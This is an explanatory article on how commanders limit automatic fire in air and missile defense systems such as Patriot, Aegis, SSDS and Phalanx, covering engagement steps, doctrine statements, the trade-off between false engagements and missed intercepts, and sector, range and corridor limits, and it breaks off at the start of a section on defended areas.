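# How limits on automatic fire are specified in air and missile defense

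## What an automatic engagement is and why its limits matter

An air and missile defense is a set of radars, computers and weapons that destroys incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets or drones before they reach their targets. Many such defenses wait for a person to order each shot. Some can also carry out an automatic engagement, in which the computer detects an object, classifies it as a threat and fires without that order, while the crew watches and may step in. Commanders limit automatic fire by deciding beforehand where, when and at what kinds of objects the computer may fire on its own. Together, these conditions make up the engagement envelope.

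The best-documented examples are mostly American. Aegis, the combat system of U.S. Navy cruisers and destroyers, can engage aircraft and cruise missiles over both sea and land, and a land-based version in Europe defends against ballistic missiles (*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, 2020). Aegis crews write many of their limits as stored if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. For ships without Aegis, such as aircraft carriers, the Navy built the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), an automated system that connects existing sensors and weapons (Norcutt, *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture*, 2001). SSDS has the narrower goal of protecting the ship that carries it from cruise missiles (Whitely, *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, 2001).

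Phalanx is a 20 mm Gatling gun with its own radar, used against missiles that have got past all other defenses. A land version, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM), protects bases. Patriot is the U.S. Army's truck-mounted missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down short-range rockets. It calculates where each rocket will land, so it does not have to intercept those headed for open ground.

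### One engagement, step by step

Public documents describe the Patriot system's engagement process, from detection to the end of the engagement, in unusual detail. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for Patriot battalions, divides the process into nine steps. The Army has upgraded the system several times since, but its general air defense manual (U.S. Army, 2020) lists six steps in much the same order.

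The radar begins by searching an assigned sector of sky. When it detects an object and can follow it steadily, the computer opens a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and course. Every later step relies on the track. If the track is wrong, or matches no real object, the computer can discover this only from other data about the same track. Crews can set a crude limit at this stage by narrowing the search, but the radar will then detect some targets late or never.

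Two judgments follow, and they are easy to confuse. Classification determines what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radar emissions). Identification determines whose side it is on. In Patriot's automatic identification mode, the computer keeps a score for each track, adding points for friendly signs and subtracting them for hostile ones. The signs include location, speed, jamming and the reply to a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). Based on the total, the computer labels the track a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile.

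The computer then checks the track's identity against the weapons control status, a standing order that can cover a battery's whole area or one mapped block of it. Under "weapons free" the computer may engage hostiles and unknowns, under "weapons tight" only hostiles, and under "weapons hold" nothing. It never engages a track labeled friendly. These limits restrict the crew much less. An operator can still engage a hostile by hand inside a hold area, and can engage a track labeled friendly after relabeling it hostile.

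A track that survives this check goes through a threat assessment against a list of defended places, each with a priority. The computer works out how long the crew can afford to wait:

time to last launch = target's time to reach the defended place − interceptor's flight time

In a hypothetical case, if a target is 40 seconds from an airfield and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, 15 seconds remain in which to launch. The computer then queues eligible tracks, mostly by the importance of the place they threaten, and reorders the queue every second. To conserve missiles, a preset cutoff tied to the target's priority can also prevent automatic fire.

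At the launch decision, the computer predicts where an interceptor fired at that moment would meet the target. If that point is outside the sector the radar can track, the target drops off the queue. Otherwise it stays in the queue, visible to the operators, for at least a review period, which the Army lets units set from 0 to 30 seconds. This period is the operators' main chance to veto the automatic engagement, that is, to order it stopped.

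Just before launch, the computer checks again for a cease-fire order or a change in the target's identity, picks a launcher and sends a last IFF query. A valid reply stops the launch. If the IFF equipment is not working, the computer skips the query and continues the engagement.

Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and switching off the radar destroys any interceptors in the air. Kill assessment follows the expected intercept. If neither a kill nor a miss is established within a set delay, the computer records a miss and makes the target eligible for engagement again. In automatic mode, an uncertain result can therefore lead to a second launch that nobody has ordered.

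Some of the stops in this sequence come from the weapon's physical limits, and others from limits on permission to fire. No order can bring a target within reach if it is beyond the radar's sector or too far away for the interceptor to catch. Permission limits apply even to targets within reach. For example, the computer will not engage a hostile aircraft in a hold area, even if it would be easy to hit. Commanders can change these permission limits within seconds by changing a status.

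### Who gives the order

In manual mode, a person picks the target and orders the shot, and the equipment aims and guides it. In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects, sorts and ranks targets and recommends engagements, but a person must press a switch for each one. In automatic mode, the computer engages the ranked targets in turn on its own, though operators can still stop it or engage something else by hand.

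Patriot follows nearly the same steps in its semi-automatic and automatic modes, but if the operator does nothing, perhaps from distraction or confusion, it holds fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with some 35 years' experience of the system, describes the operator's job in automatic mode as supervision and argues that people do it badly. They have to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens, then understand a strange situation within seconds. He also criticizes the automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew could steer an engagement under way. If he is right, most of the human judgment in an automatic engagement is made earlier by whoever enters the settings, perhaps at another headquarters, and good settings matter more than a watchful crew.

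Accounts differ on how the Army meant crews to use automatic mode. Hawley recalls that the guidance was to avoid it when Patriot entered service in 1984, and he places the Army's embrace of it after the 1991 Gulf War. But the U.S. Army's manual of February 1987 already made automatic the preferred mode, because planners expected future wars to be very intense. Both can be right if the guidance changed between 1984 and 1987. In that case, the Army was recommending automatic fire against aircraft, since Patriot could not engage ballistic missiles until it was upgraded from 1988. The manual is better evidence than Hawley's recollection of what the Army taught in 1987, but it is much weaker evidence of what crews did.

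### Why crews hand the decision over

The usual reason is time, and for a ship under attack from a low-flying missile the arithmetic is short. Radar travels in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and distant. With heights in meters, the distance in kilometers at which a radar can first see an object is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

For an antenna 16 meters above the water and a missile skimming at 5 meters, this gives 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 86 seconds. One flying at 850 meters per second covers it in about 30. Doubling the antenna's height to 32 meters adds only about 8 seconds against the faster missile.

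The crew does not get all of that time, because the interceptor needs some of it to reach the missile. Boord and Hoffman calculate in *Missile Defense Problem* that a missile flying at the speed of sound comes 3.43 km closer during a 10-second reaction time. At 850 meters per second, it comes 8.5 km closer, a third of the distance at which the ship first detected it.

An example shows the effect on the number of shots. All the figures in this paragraph are invented except the two missile speeds and the horizon. Suppose the system needs 6 seconds from first detection to launch, and having a person decide on the first shot adds 10 seconds. The interceptor flies at 900 meters per second, the system needs 2 seconds after each attempt to determine whether it succeeded, and no intercept is possible closer than 3 km. The ship fires one interceptor at a time.

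| Incoming missile | Who decides | Distance of first intercept | Attempts possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | Computer | 17.9 km | 5 |
| 300 m/s | Person | 15.7 km | 5 |
| 850 m/s | Computer | 10.6 km | 2 |
| 850 m/s | Person | 6.2 km | 1 |

The ten seconds of thought make no important difference against the slow missile, but they leave no time for a second shot at the fast one. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of a hit (also an invented figure), losing that shot raises the chance that the missile gets through from 9 percent to 30 percent. A Patriot-style review period of 30 seconds would use up the fast missile's whole flight.

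This sketch favors the defense because it assumes that only one missile is coming and that the radar picks it out of the sea clutter the instant it clears the horizon. When several missiles arrive together, a person who handles them one at a time falls further behind with each. Despite his doubts about automatic mode, Hawley accepts that saturation attacks by ballistic missiles require something like it, and he considers the details of even a single ballistic missile engagement too complex and too fast for a person to work through. Phalanx starts even later, because it engages whatever the other defenses have missed. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes weapons of this class as designed for automated responses faster than human reaction. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file, Phalanx does its own search, evaluation, tracking, firing and kill assessment.

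By the same formula, an aircraft at 10,000 meters comes over the horizon of that antenna, mounted at 16 meters, at about 430 km. At 250 meters per second, roughly an airliner's cruising speed, it would need almost half an hour to arrive. The radar may not detect it that far out, and a hostile aircraft can release a weapon long before it gets close, but the crew usually has minutes. The need for speed justifies automatic fire against low, fast or numerous missiles, but it is a much weaker reason for automatic fire against aircraft in general, which are also the objects most likely to have friends or civilians on board.

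### Two ways to be wrong

A false engagement occurs when a defense fires at something that is not a threat, such as a friendly or civil aircraft, a piece of debris, or a track that matches no real object. If it is an attack on one's own or allied forces, it is also fratricide. A defense can also fail to fire at a real incoming missile. Limits on automatic fire exist mainly to prevent false engagements, but nearly all of them make a failure to fire somewhat more likely.

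A rule that allows automatic fire only at tracks faster than 400 meters per second (an invented threshold) would spare every airliner, but also every missile that flies below the speed of sound. Lowering the threshold to 200 would make the slow missiles eligible again, along with the airliners. Adding a condition that the track be below 100 meters would separate the two much better, but the rule would then exclude a missile that climbs and dives on the ship. More information about the track can reduce both errors, firing on airliners and failing to fire on missiles. Without it, moving the threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other.

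The best trade-off depends on what is in the sky. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 civil aircraft and one hostile missile pass a ship in a month. With a loose envelope that admits 99 percent of missiles and 0.1 percent of civil aircraft, the ship would be expected to fire on two civil aircraft that month. A tighter envelope that admits 90 percent of missiles and 0.01 percent of civil aircraft cuts that number to 0.2, but leaves a one-in-ten chance that the ship does not fire at the missile. In peacetime, few captains would hesitate to choose the tighter envelope. If fifty missiles were on the way and civil flights were grounded, the loose one would clearly be better. No envelope is right for all conditions, and one that suited last week's traffic may be dangerous today.

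The U.S. Army's 1987 Patriot manual provides three sets of identification scores, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. It recommends a hold status over the general area to best protect friendly aircraft, a tight status where enemy aircraft are few and protecting friendly aircraft still matters, and a free zone to engage as many targets as possible.

Tightening the limits on automatic fire can weaken a defense in ways that may never become visible. After Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the Air Force required its authorization for every Patriot shot, even in self-defense. Hawley judges that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, and that the order therefore effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck. A false engagement leaves wreckage and an inquiry, but an envelope too narrow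 to stop an attack seems sound until one comes, so the evidence about limits is drawn more from false engagements than from failures to engage.

### What is public and what is classified

Public documents describe most of the structure of these limits but few of the numbers. Patriot's 1987 manual gives the order of the steps, the rules for each weapons control status and the range of the operator's review period. It leaves to a classified companion volume the points that each friendly or hostile sign is worth, the delay before the computer records a miss, and the factors that decide which battery fires. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual is more general, explaining sectors of fire and when a unit should fire again but not the settings of any particular system. The Navy's public descriptions cover what the ships' equipment can do, but rarely what a captain allowed it to do on a given day.

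Outsiders can therefore know which settings exist and what each one does, but seldom the values a crew used. The main exceptions are accidents, after which governments have sometimes released parts of an investigation.

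## Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Each doctrine statement on an Aegis ship has an "if" part and a "then" part. The "if" part lists conditions on a track's range and bearing (compass direction) from the ship, altitude, speed, course and identity. The rule applies only to tracks that meet all the listed conditions. The "then" part gives the computer's action, which may be to label the track, alert the crew, prepare an engagement for a person to approve, or fire.

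*Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) lists five kinds of doctrine statement, two of which, Auto-SM and Auto-Special, control missiles. The other three handle tracks. Under IFF doctrine, the computer sends a coded identification query to tracks within chosen ranges and bearings. Under identification doctrine, it labels tracks by altitude, speed and course. Crews mostly use this for airliners, which fly predictably. Under drop-track doctrine, it deletes tracks that are probably clutter (radar echoes from waves, rain or land) before anyone spends time on them.

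The kinds of doctrine statements depend on each other. Navy crews sort tracks into five identities: friend, neutral, unknown, suspect and hostile. A suspect track's behavior looks potentially hostile, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. A weapons statement that spares neutral aircraft will protect an airliner only if an identification statement or a sailor has already labeled it neutral.

### The four engagement settings

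In *Army of None*, Scharre describes four engagement settings that he saw demonstrated at a Navy simulation center. Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage, had sailors there fire at simulated targets in each setting.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does | Time to fire in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Works through the firing solution (where and when to launch), then fires | Well under a minute |
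| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Makes the final decision and fires | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Works out more of it | Must still act before the missile launches | No figure |
| Auto-Special | Does everything, including firing | Watches and can stop it | A few heartbeats |

SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air defense missile. Despite its name, Auto SM is a semi-automatic mode, like Semi-Auto, because a person must still act before each launch. Only Auto-Special is automatic. Calfee likewise distinguishes statements that prepare a missile so that a sailor need only press the fire button from statements that complete the engagement.

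A captain can use several settings at once because each doctrine statement has its own. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing, but an Aegis captain can allow automatic fire only where time is shortest and still have a person decide whether to fire on aircraft.

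The demonstration times come from a practiced team facing one target at a time. Galluch told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But the watch team has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats. They can miss missiles that arrive from several directions. On a busy ship, automation therefore reduces the demands on the team's attention as well as the time needed to respond.

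### One statement and four tracks

The Navy does not publish its ships' statements, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose a ship has a hostile coast to its west, and its captain approves this statement:

- If range is less than 20 km
- and bearing is between 180° and 360°
- and altitude is below 300 m
- and speed is above 150 m/s
- and course is within 10° of straight toward the ship
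- and identity is unknown, suspect or hostile,
- then engage automatically.

Four tracks appear, each 15 km away on a bearing of 250° and heading straight for the ship. They meet the conditions on range, bearing and course, so the outcome for each depends on the other three conditions.

| Track | Altitude | Speed | Identity | Conditions it fails | Does the computer fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
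| Sea-skimming missile | 5 m | 290 m/s | Unknown | None | Yes |
| Airliner | 10,000 m | 240 m/s | Neutral | Altitude, identity | No |
| Returning friendly fighter | 250 m | 200 m/s | Friend | Identity | No |
| Slow drone | 100 m | 50 m/s | Unknown | Speed | No |

If the captain worries about drones and lowers the speed condition from 150 to 40 m/s, the computer fires at the drone, and the other three outcomes stay the same. But the new condition also covers any helicopter or light aircraft that flies low toward the ship without answering an IFF query. The captain gains little, since a drone at 50 m/s takes five minutes to cover 15 km, which is plenty of time for a person to order the shot.

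A track that fails more of the statement's conditions is better protected from automatic fire. The airliner fails two, identity and altitude, so if someone labeled it unknown by mistake, its altitude would still exclude it unless it was landing nearby. The fighter fails only the identity condition. If its IFF equipment broke on the way home and the ship's crew lost track of its identity, its label could change to unknown, and the computer would fire even though nobody had changed the statement.

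Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the set of tracks a statement covers. To cover more tracks, a crew must loosen or remove a condition, or write another statement.

### When statements overlap

Suppose the captain restores the 150 m/s condition and adds a second statement, also invented for this example, to cover the drone. It applies to any unknown, suspect or hostile track within 40 km that is flying toward the ship at more than 40 m/s. Its action is Auto SM, so the computer prepares the shot and a person fires. The drone meets only the second statement's conditions, so a sailor now decides whether to shoot it down.

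The missile meets the criteria of both statements, which conflict because one calls for the computer to fire and the other for it to wait. If the software gives priority to the more automatic action, the ship fires at once and the second statement has no effect. If it gives priority to the more cautious action, the second statement cancels the first, and a captain who meant only to add protection against drones has switched off automatic fire against missiles. Neither Scharre nor Calfee says which rule Aegis uses. Galluch says his crews test how their statements overlap, which they would need to do under either rule.

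Statements can also interfere indirectly. Suppose the crew has a drop-track statement that deletes any track slower than 60 m/s, to clear sea clutter from the screens. It would probably delete the drone's track before either weapons statement could apply to it. A ship's engagement envelope therefore depends on all the active statements together, including those that don't involve weapons.

### From draft to launch

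According to Galluch, the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis form a doctrine review board months before a deployment. They consider the ship's missions, the intelligence and the region, and recommend statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the Western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the Navy's specification for combat system manuals, requires a volume to help crews develop ship doctrine, which must cover the system's capabilities and limitations in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation.

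Crews usually group statements into non-saturation packages, for when people can examine each threat, and saturation packages, for attacks that would overwhelm them. Galluch describes grouping his saturation packages so that one button activates them all.

Aegis testing begins ashore. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, describes how engineers connected the Aegis control elements at a land-based site before delivery and simulated some of the sensors and weapons. Such tests can check the software that applies doctrine statements, but not the statements that a captain will approve years later for a particular sea.

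The crew's first task on arriving in theater, Scharre writes, is to activate the weapons statements and see whether anything in the local traffic or environment would make the ship fire in peacetime. The crew can do this safely because of the Fire Inhibit Switch, which works with a key. Inserting the key turns on a red light, and turning the key to the right changes the light to green. The ship's weapons can fire only on green. On red, or with the key removed, the switch disables them in hardware, so no software error can launch a missile. Galluch told Scharre that there is then "no voltage that can be applied to light the wick".

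Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates that authority in written orders to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat information center. Once the crew has written and tested the statements, activating them takes seconds. Galluch therefore saw no reason to sail with them active unless he expected a fight, and he described spending months in the Gulf with none active.

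In Scharre's demonstration, the key stayed on red even after the crew had activated an Auto-Special statement. The tactical action officer turned it to green when the simulated threat appeared, the computer fired, and the officer turned it back. The crew then repeated the shot and destroyed their missile in flight by pressing an abort button. Used this way, the key requires roughly one human decision per engagement, made before the shot. In a saturation attack, the officer would presumably have to leave the key on green. Turning it back to red would then stop all the ship's weapons at once, so the officer could not use it to block one doubtful shot and let the rest through.

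Scharre contrasts Aegis, where the captain approves the rules, with Patriot in 2003, where crews chose among a handful of modes whose rules designers had written years before. Galluch had eighteen years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships when he took command. The officer who made the decision in Patriot's first shootdown of an allied aircraft was a 22-year-old second lieutenant.

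Scharre supports his favorable view by noting that no Aegis ship had a similar accident in the nearly thirty years after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. That record ended in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a returning American fighter. Even the years without such an accident are weak evidence about automatic fire. If other captains sailed as Galluch did, their doctrine statements were inactive most of the time and had few chances to cause a false engagement.

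### The Ship Self-Defense System

On the Navy's aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, SSDS also applies doctrine to decide on engagements. In its report for 2024, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, listed the system's weapons as short-range missiles and the Phalanx gun. A crew can limit SSDS to displaying "recommend engage", according to a Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*. In automatic mode, the system fires, jams the incoming missile's radar or launches decoys by itself.

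Its designers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had to allow for the same shortage of time that Aegis crews face. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives the example of a sea-skimming missile that hits the ship 20 seconds after it comes into view, while a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds.

Prengaman and colleagues then ask how the system can fire automatically without firing at the wrong things, such as clutter, allied aircraft, or duplicate tracks of a missile the ship is already tracking. They warn that if the system fired at targets that weren't there, the captain would quickly lose confidence in it and might refuse to use automatic mode at all.

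One approach is to set a separate limit on error for each step of an engagement, according to the harm a mistake would do. Pointing a targeting radar at an empty patch of sky does little harm, so the computer can do it on weak evidence, but launching a missile requires much stronger evidence. The system can therefore begin the low-risk steps early and save seconds without loosening the rule for firing.

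SSDS applies a second test that the Aegis examples above lack. According to *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001), the computer fires only if a track meets the criteria for automatic self-defense and has sufficient "track quality". The criteria define what a threat looks like, and the quality score measures how likely the track is to be real.

### "Many, many years" between false engagements

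Thomas and colleagues write that automated self-defense needs the average time between false engagements to be "many, many years". They give no figure, so the arithmetic here uses an invented target of one false engagement in 20 years.

Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours. Not every false track leads to a shot, because most will fail some condition in the firing rule. The tolerable rate is therefore

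false tracks per hour = 1 ÷ (175,000 × share of false tracks that meet the firing conditions)

| Share that meets the conditions (invented) | Tolerable false tracks per hour | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0000057 | 20 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00057 | 73 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.057 | 17.5 hours |

Tight conditions make the radar's task far easier. But the target is less strict than it sounds when applied across a whole navy. If 30 ships (again an invented number) each met it and kept automatic fire on all the time, the fleet would average one false engagement about every eight months.

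One way to reach such low rates is to measure radial speed, the rate at which an object approaches the radar along the line of sight. The radar gets this from the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency of an echo from a moving object. Without radial speed, a typical surveillance radar declares a new track after four detections in seven opportunities, each close to where a moving object should be. Clutter sometimes produces that pattern by chance, but its echoes seldom agree in radial speed as successive echoes from a real missile do. For example, if clutter showed radial speeds spread evenly over a range of 600 m/s, and the computer matched two echoes only if they differed by less than 3 m/s (both figures invented), about one random pair in a hundred would pass.

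Because each match is stronger evidence, the computer needs fewer of them. Thomas and colleagues describe tracks that the computer declares after two or three detections. For one radar, the AN/SPS-49A, a single detection is enough if the object is closing fast and is only a short time from the ship. If the radar sweeps the sky every 4 seconds (an invented figure), four detections span at least 12 seconds and two span at least 4. Needing two detections instead of four would then save 8 of the 20 seconds in the case that Prengaman and colleagues describe.

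Matching radial speeds is still not enough. Thomas and colleagues say that no tracking system can meet the false-engagement requirement alone, so SSDS adds the quality score. When the tracker declares a track, it estimates how many false tracks per hour it would declare in clutter that dense, and reports the result on a logarithmic scale:

quality at the start = log₁₀ (1 ÷ expected false tracks per hour)

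A score of 2 means one false track in 100 hours. The 20-year target corresponds to a score of about 5.2, if every false track that met the conditions led to a shot. If a track meets the firing conditions but scores too low, the computer waits for more detections. For each new one, it calculates the chance that random clutter would have landed close enough to be mistaken for the same object:

P = 1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ

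Here A is the size of the window in which the computer expects the object, G is the size of the whole self-defense region, and N is the number of detections in that region per sweep. In an invented example, the window takes up a thousandth of the region and each sweep brings 10 detections. P is then about 0.01, so each further detection makes a false track a hundred times less likely and adds 2 to the score. A track that starts at 2 reaches 6 after two more sweeps, and the computer may then fire.

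Near a coast or in rough seas, each sweep might bring 100 detections. P rises to about 0.095, each further detection adds only about 1, and the same track needs four more sweeps. At 4 seconds a sweep, the wait grows from 8 seconds to 16, nearly the missile's whole flight in the 20-second case. SSDS can shorten the wait by combining detections from several radars. But with any fixed limit on false engagements, more clutter delays firing, and a captain who wants to fire sooner has to accept a higher risk of a false engagement.

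The Navy cannot confirm a 20-year figure by testing. If false engagements came at random once every 20 years on average, a ship would still have a 5 percent chance of going 60 years without one, so a tester who wanted 95 percent confidence would need 60 years of automatic operation without a false engagement. According to Prengaman and colleagues, the Navy tested the first version of SSDS at Wallops Island, Virginia, and aboard the USS Ashland in 1996 and 1997, and then installed it on 12 ships. Each of those ships would have needed five years of continuous automatic operation to reach 60 years in total. By the same reasoning, an Aegis crew that watches its statements for three days with the key on red and sees no false trigger can rule out only rates above about one a day.

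The requirement therefore depends on a calculation that assumes clutter appears at random. If a source of false echoes stayed in one place or moved steadily, that assumption would be wrong and the score would overstate how safe it was to fire.

Much of the Navy's published ship self-defense testing concerns failures to stop incoming missiles rather than mistaken firings. The program that DOT&E reviewed in its report for 2022 measures the probability that a ship defeats every missile in a raid. As of that report, the Navy had not finished the tests it planned in 2008 for its littoral combat ships and the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford.

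Track quality also does nothing to prevent fratricide. A friendly fighter that flies steadily toward the ship in clear weather produces a track with a very high score. Only the identity condition can stop the shot, as in the example of the four tracks.

### Clear rules and uncertain data

A major advantage of doctrine statements is that people can read them. A captain can look at a rule, predict what it will do with a given track, test the prediction and change one number if the result is wrong. This becomes harder as statements accumulate. A hypothetical package of ten statements with six conditions each has 60 settings to check and 45 pairs of statements that might overlap. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, argue that full automation would be dangerous because geography, environment and tactics vary too widely to do without human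 judgment. Their objection is weaker against a narrow statement for sea-skimming missiles than against a package meant to cover all aircraft and missiles.

The chief weakness is that each condition depends on the accuracy of the track, and the radar data behind the track can be poor without the crew noticing. Filipoff reports in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that in 20 live-fire exercises, the range at which SPY-1, the main Aegis radar, established a track varied by a factor of three to four, depending on the environment. Temperature, humidity and wind change how radar energy travels through the air, which can hide a target, create false contacts, or make a target seem to change direction.

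Any of these could cause the invented statement above to fail. If atmospheric conditions delayed the track until the missile was 7 km away, the 20 km range condition would be useless, and the ship would have 24 seconds left instead of 69. If refraction made the missile appear to fly 15° off its true course, the track would fail the 10° course condition and the computer, following the rule as written, would hold fire.

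The Navy met this problem in October 2016, when American warships came under missile fire in the Red Sea. Filipoff quotes the Navy's center for surface warfare tactics as saying that, until then, its best understanding of how the environment affects the system had come from simulations and from exercises off Virginia and Southern California. Afterward, the center updated the doctrines for Aegis, SSDS and the SPY radar. The Navy could correct its doctrines once it knew what was wrong, but it found out only in combat, even though the Aegis program had funded research on such effects since 1982.

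Filipoff argues that the Navy could have known sooner. By 2001, Johns Hopkins engineers had tested small rockets and helicopters carrying weather sensors to measure these conditions at sea, but he finds almost none in operational use. He also cites an article by Captain Jim Kilby, who commanded an Aegis cruiser and devised his own way to track his radar's transmit power. Filipoff infers from this that the fleet had no meaningful standard for tracking it. He is a critic working from published articles, and he acknowledges that the Navy may have changed its practice since Kilby wrote.

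## Sector, range and altitude limits

Range, bearing and altitude, three of the six conditions in the invented Aegis statement, concern only where a track is. Such geometric limits are popular because a commander can draw them on a map and because position is what a radar measures best. They also require no judgment about what the object is. But they have two weaknesses, both of which have led to deaths. A limit drawn on a map works only if the system's heading is correct, and a limit on targets does not limit where the rounds fired at them land.

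### Sectors

Patriot's radar faces one way while it operates and steers its beam electronically within a sector, so battalion staffs must decide in advance which way each battery will face. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), a manual for Patriot battalions, calls that direction the primary target line. Staffs also choose secondary lines, to which a battery can turn if the attack comes from elsewhere.

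If three batteries' lines converge, their fire overlaps and the defense survives the loss of one battery, but they cover less sky than they would with parallel or diverging lines. Convergence also helps when an aircraft jams the radars. A jammed radar can often still find the jammer's direction but not its distance, and two batteries in different places can work out the distance from where their bearings cross. Without the second bearing, the computer has no reliable range to compare with a range limit.

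For aircraft, the manual recommends lines that converge on the expected approach. For ballistic missiles, it recommends pointing each battery at the suspected launch site, because the computer handles a missile more reliably the closer it flies to the line. A battalion expecting both must compromise or divide its batteries. Either way, Patriot has blind areas to its sides and rear. In 1997 the Army covered them with batteries of an older missile, Hawk.

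A firing sector can be narrower than the search sector. The crew still sees tracks across the whole search sector, but the computer may fire only on those in the firing sector. This is usually safer than narrowing the search, which also removes warning of threats outside the narrower area. Patriot operators can reduce or reshape their battery's coverage from the console.

Sectors separate friend from enemy poorly once friendly aircraft are attacking the enemy, because those aircraft return from the enemy's direction, through the middle of the sector.

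### Blocked arcs

According to NavWeaps, an online reference on naval guns, the mount of the shipboard Phalanx gun turns about 150 degrees to either side of its center, leaving about 60 degrees that it cannot face. Within the arc it can reach, cutouts stop the gun from firing while its barrels point at the ship's own mast, deck or equipment.

On ships with several mounts, one mount covers another's blocked arc. NavWeaps lists three or four mounts for aircraft carriers, two for destroyers and one for frigates. A frigate attacked from its blocked side therefore has to turn. If the missile is in the middle of the 60-degree gap and the ship turns at 3 degrees a second (an invented rate), it must turn for 10 seconds before the gun can aim.

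The mount also has a gap overhead. The latest version elevates to 85 degrees, so it cannot aim into a cone directly above it that is about 90 meters in radius at a height of 1,000 meters. The original version stopped at 80 degrees, and its cone was twice as wide.

A blocked arc protects only the ship that carries it, but it is one of the most dependable limits. It is fixed to the ship's structure, needs no map or identification, and stays correct when the ship turns.

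### Range and altitude

Every weapon can hit targets only between a minimum and a maximum range. An interceptor missile needs some distance to get up to speed and steer, and a gun's rounds spread out and slow down as they travel. A commander can set tighter limits, for example to hold fire until a track has been visible long enough for the crew to examine it.

In automatic operation, a Phalanx of the version introduced in 1988 ranks the first six threats it finds at about 9,100 meters and opens fire at about 3,600, according to NavWeaps, which puts its maximum effective range at 1,490 meters. Opening fire early makes sense because target and rounds are closing on each other. For the two missile speeds in the first section, the distances leave these times:

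| Stage | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From ranking to opening fire | 18 s | 6.5 s |
| From opening fire to effective range | 7 s | 2.5 s |
| From effective range to the ship | 5 s | 1.8 s |

The first row shows how long a sailor has to notice a mistake, which for the faster missile is barely enough time to read a display.

An altitude limit is a floor, a ceiling or both. The low ceiling that protected the airliner in the Aegis example does not protect airliners near an airport, because they have to climb through the altitudes below it. An airliner climbing at 10 meters a second (an invented rate) would spend its first five minutes below a ceiling of 3,000 meters. Hills also hide low tracks from radar. When Patriot crews set up at a site, they enter a map of the terrain that masks their radar so that they know where an aircraft could approach unseen.

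### Volumes and corridors

A volume combines these limits into an outline on the map, a floor and a ceiling, and the computer applies a particular rule to any track inside it. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual lists several that crews or their battalion load in advance: volumes with their own weapons control status, areas used in identification, boundaries that protect friendly aircraft, and restricted zones. It does not give their dimensions or explain how they interact.

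Safe-return corridors are volumes of airspace for returning friendly aircraft. The rules can forbid automatic fire on anything inside a corridor, or the system can add friendly points to the identification score of an aircraft that flies along it as instructed. A ban protects every aircraft in the corridor, including an enemy that has found it. Scoring is harder to exploit, but other evidence can outweigh the friendly points.

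Suppose a corridor is 5 km wide and runs between altitudes of 3,000 and 4,000 meters (the figures are invented). The status is hold inside the corridor and tight outside it, where the computer may engage only aircraft it labels hostile. A damaged fighter whose IFF has failed returns along the center line but sinks to 2,800 meters, below the corridor floor. The computer still does not fire, provided it labels the fighter unknown rather than hostile. If the status outside the corridor were free, the computer could fire on the fighter even with an unknown label.

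An aircraft flying at 240 meters per second moves 4.8 km, almost the width of the corridor, in the 20 seconds an interceptor might take to arrive. A target outside the corridor at launch could therefore be inside it at intercept, possibly next to a friendly aircraft, and a rule that checks only the target's present position would allow the shot. Patriot's console can display predicted intercept points, so an operator can see the problem, but the 1997 manual does not explain which position the computer checks against a volume.

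The manual treats corridors as part of procedural control, in which aircraft and air defenses avoid each other by following agreed rules of place and time. The alternative is positive control, in which controllers identify and direct aircraft as they fly. Procedural control can continue when communications fail, but only if every pilot and every battery has the same current map. If a soldier enters the latitude of a 5 km wide corridor two minutes of arc too far north, the plotted corridor shifts by 3.7 km, and an aircraft flying down the true center line is outside it. The error is not visible on the display, which shows the corridor where the soldier put it.

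### Defended areas and predicted impact points

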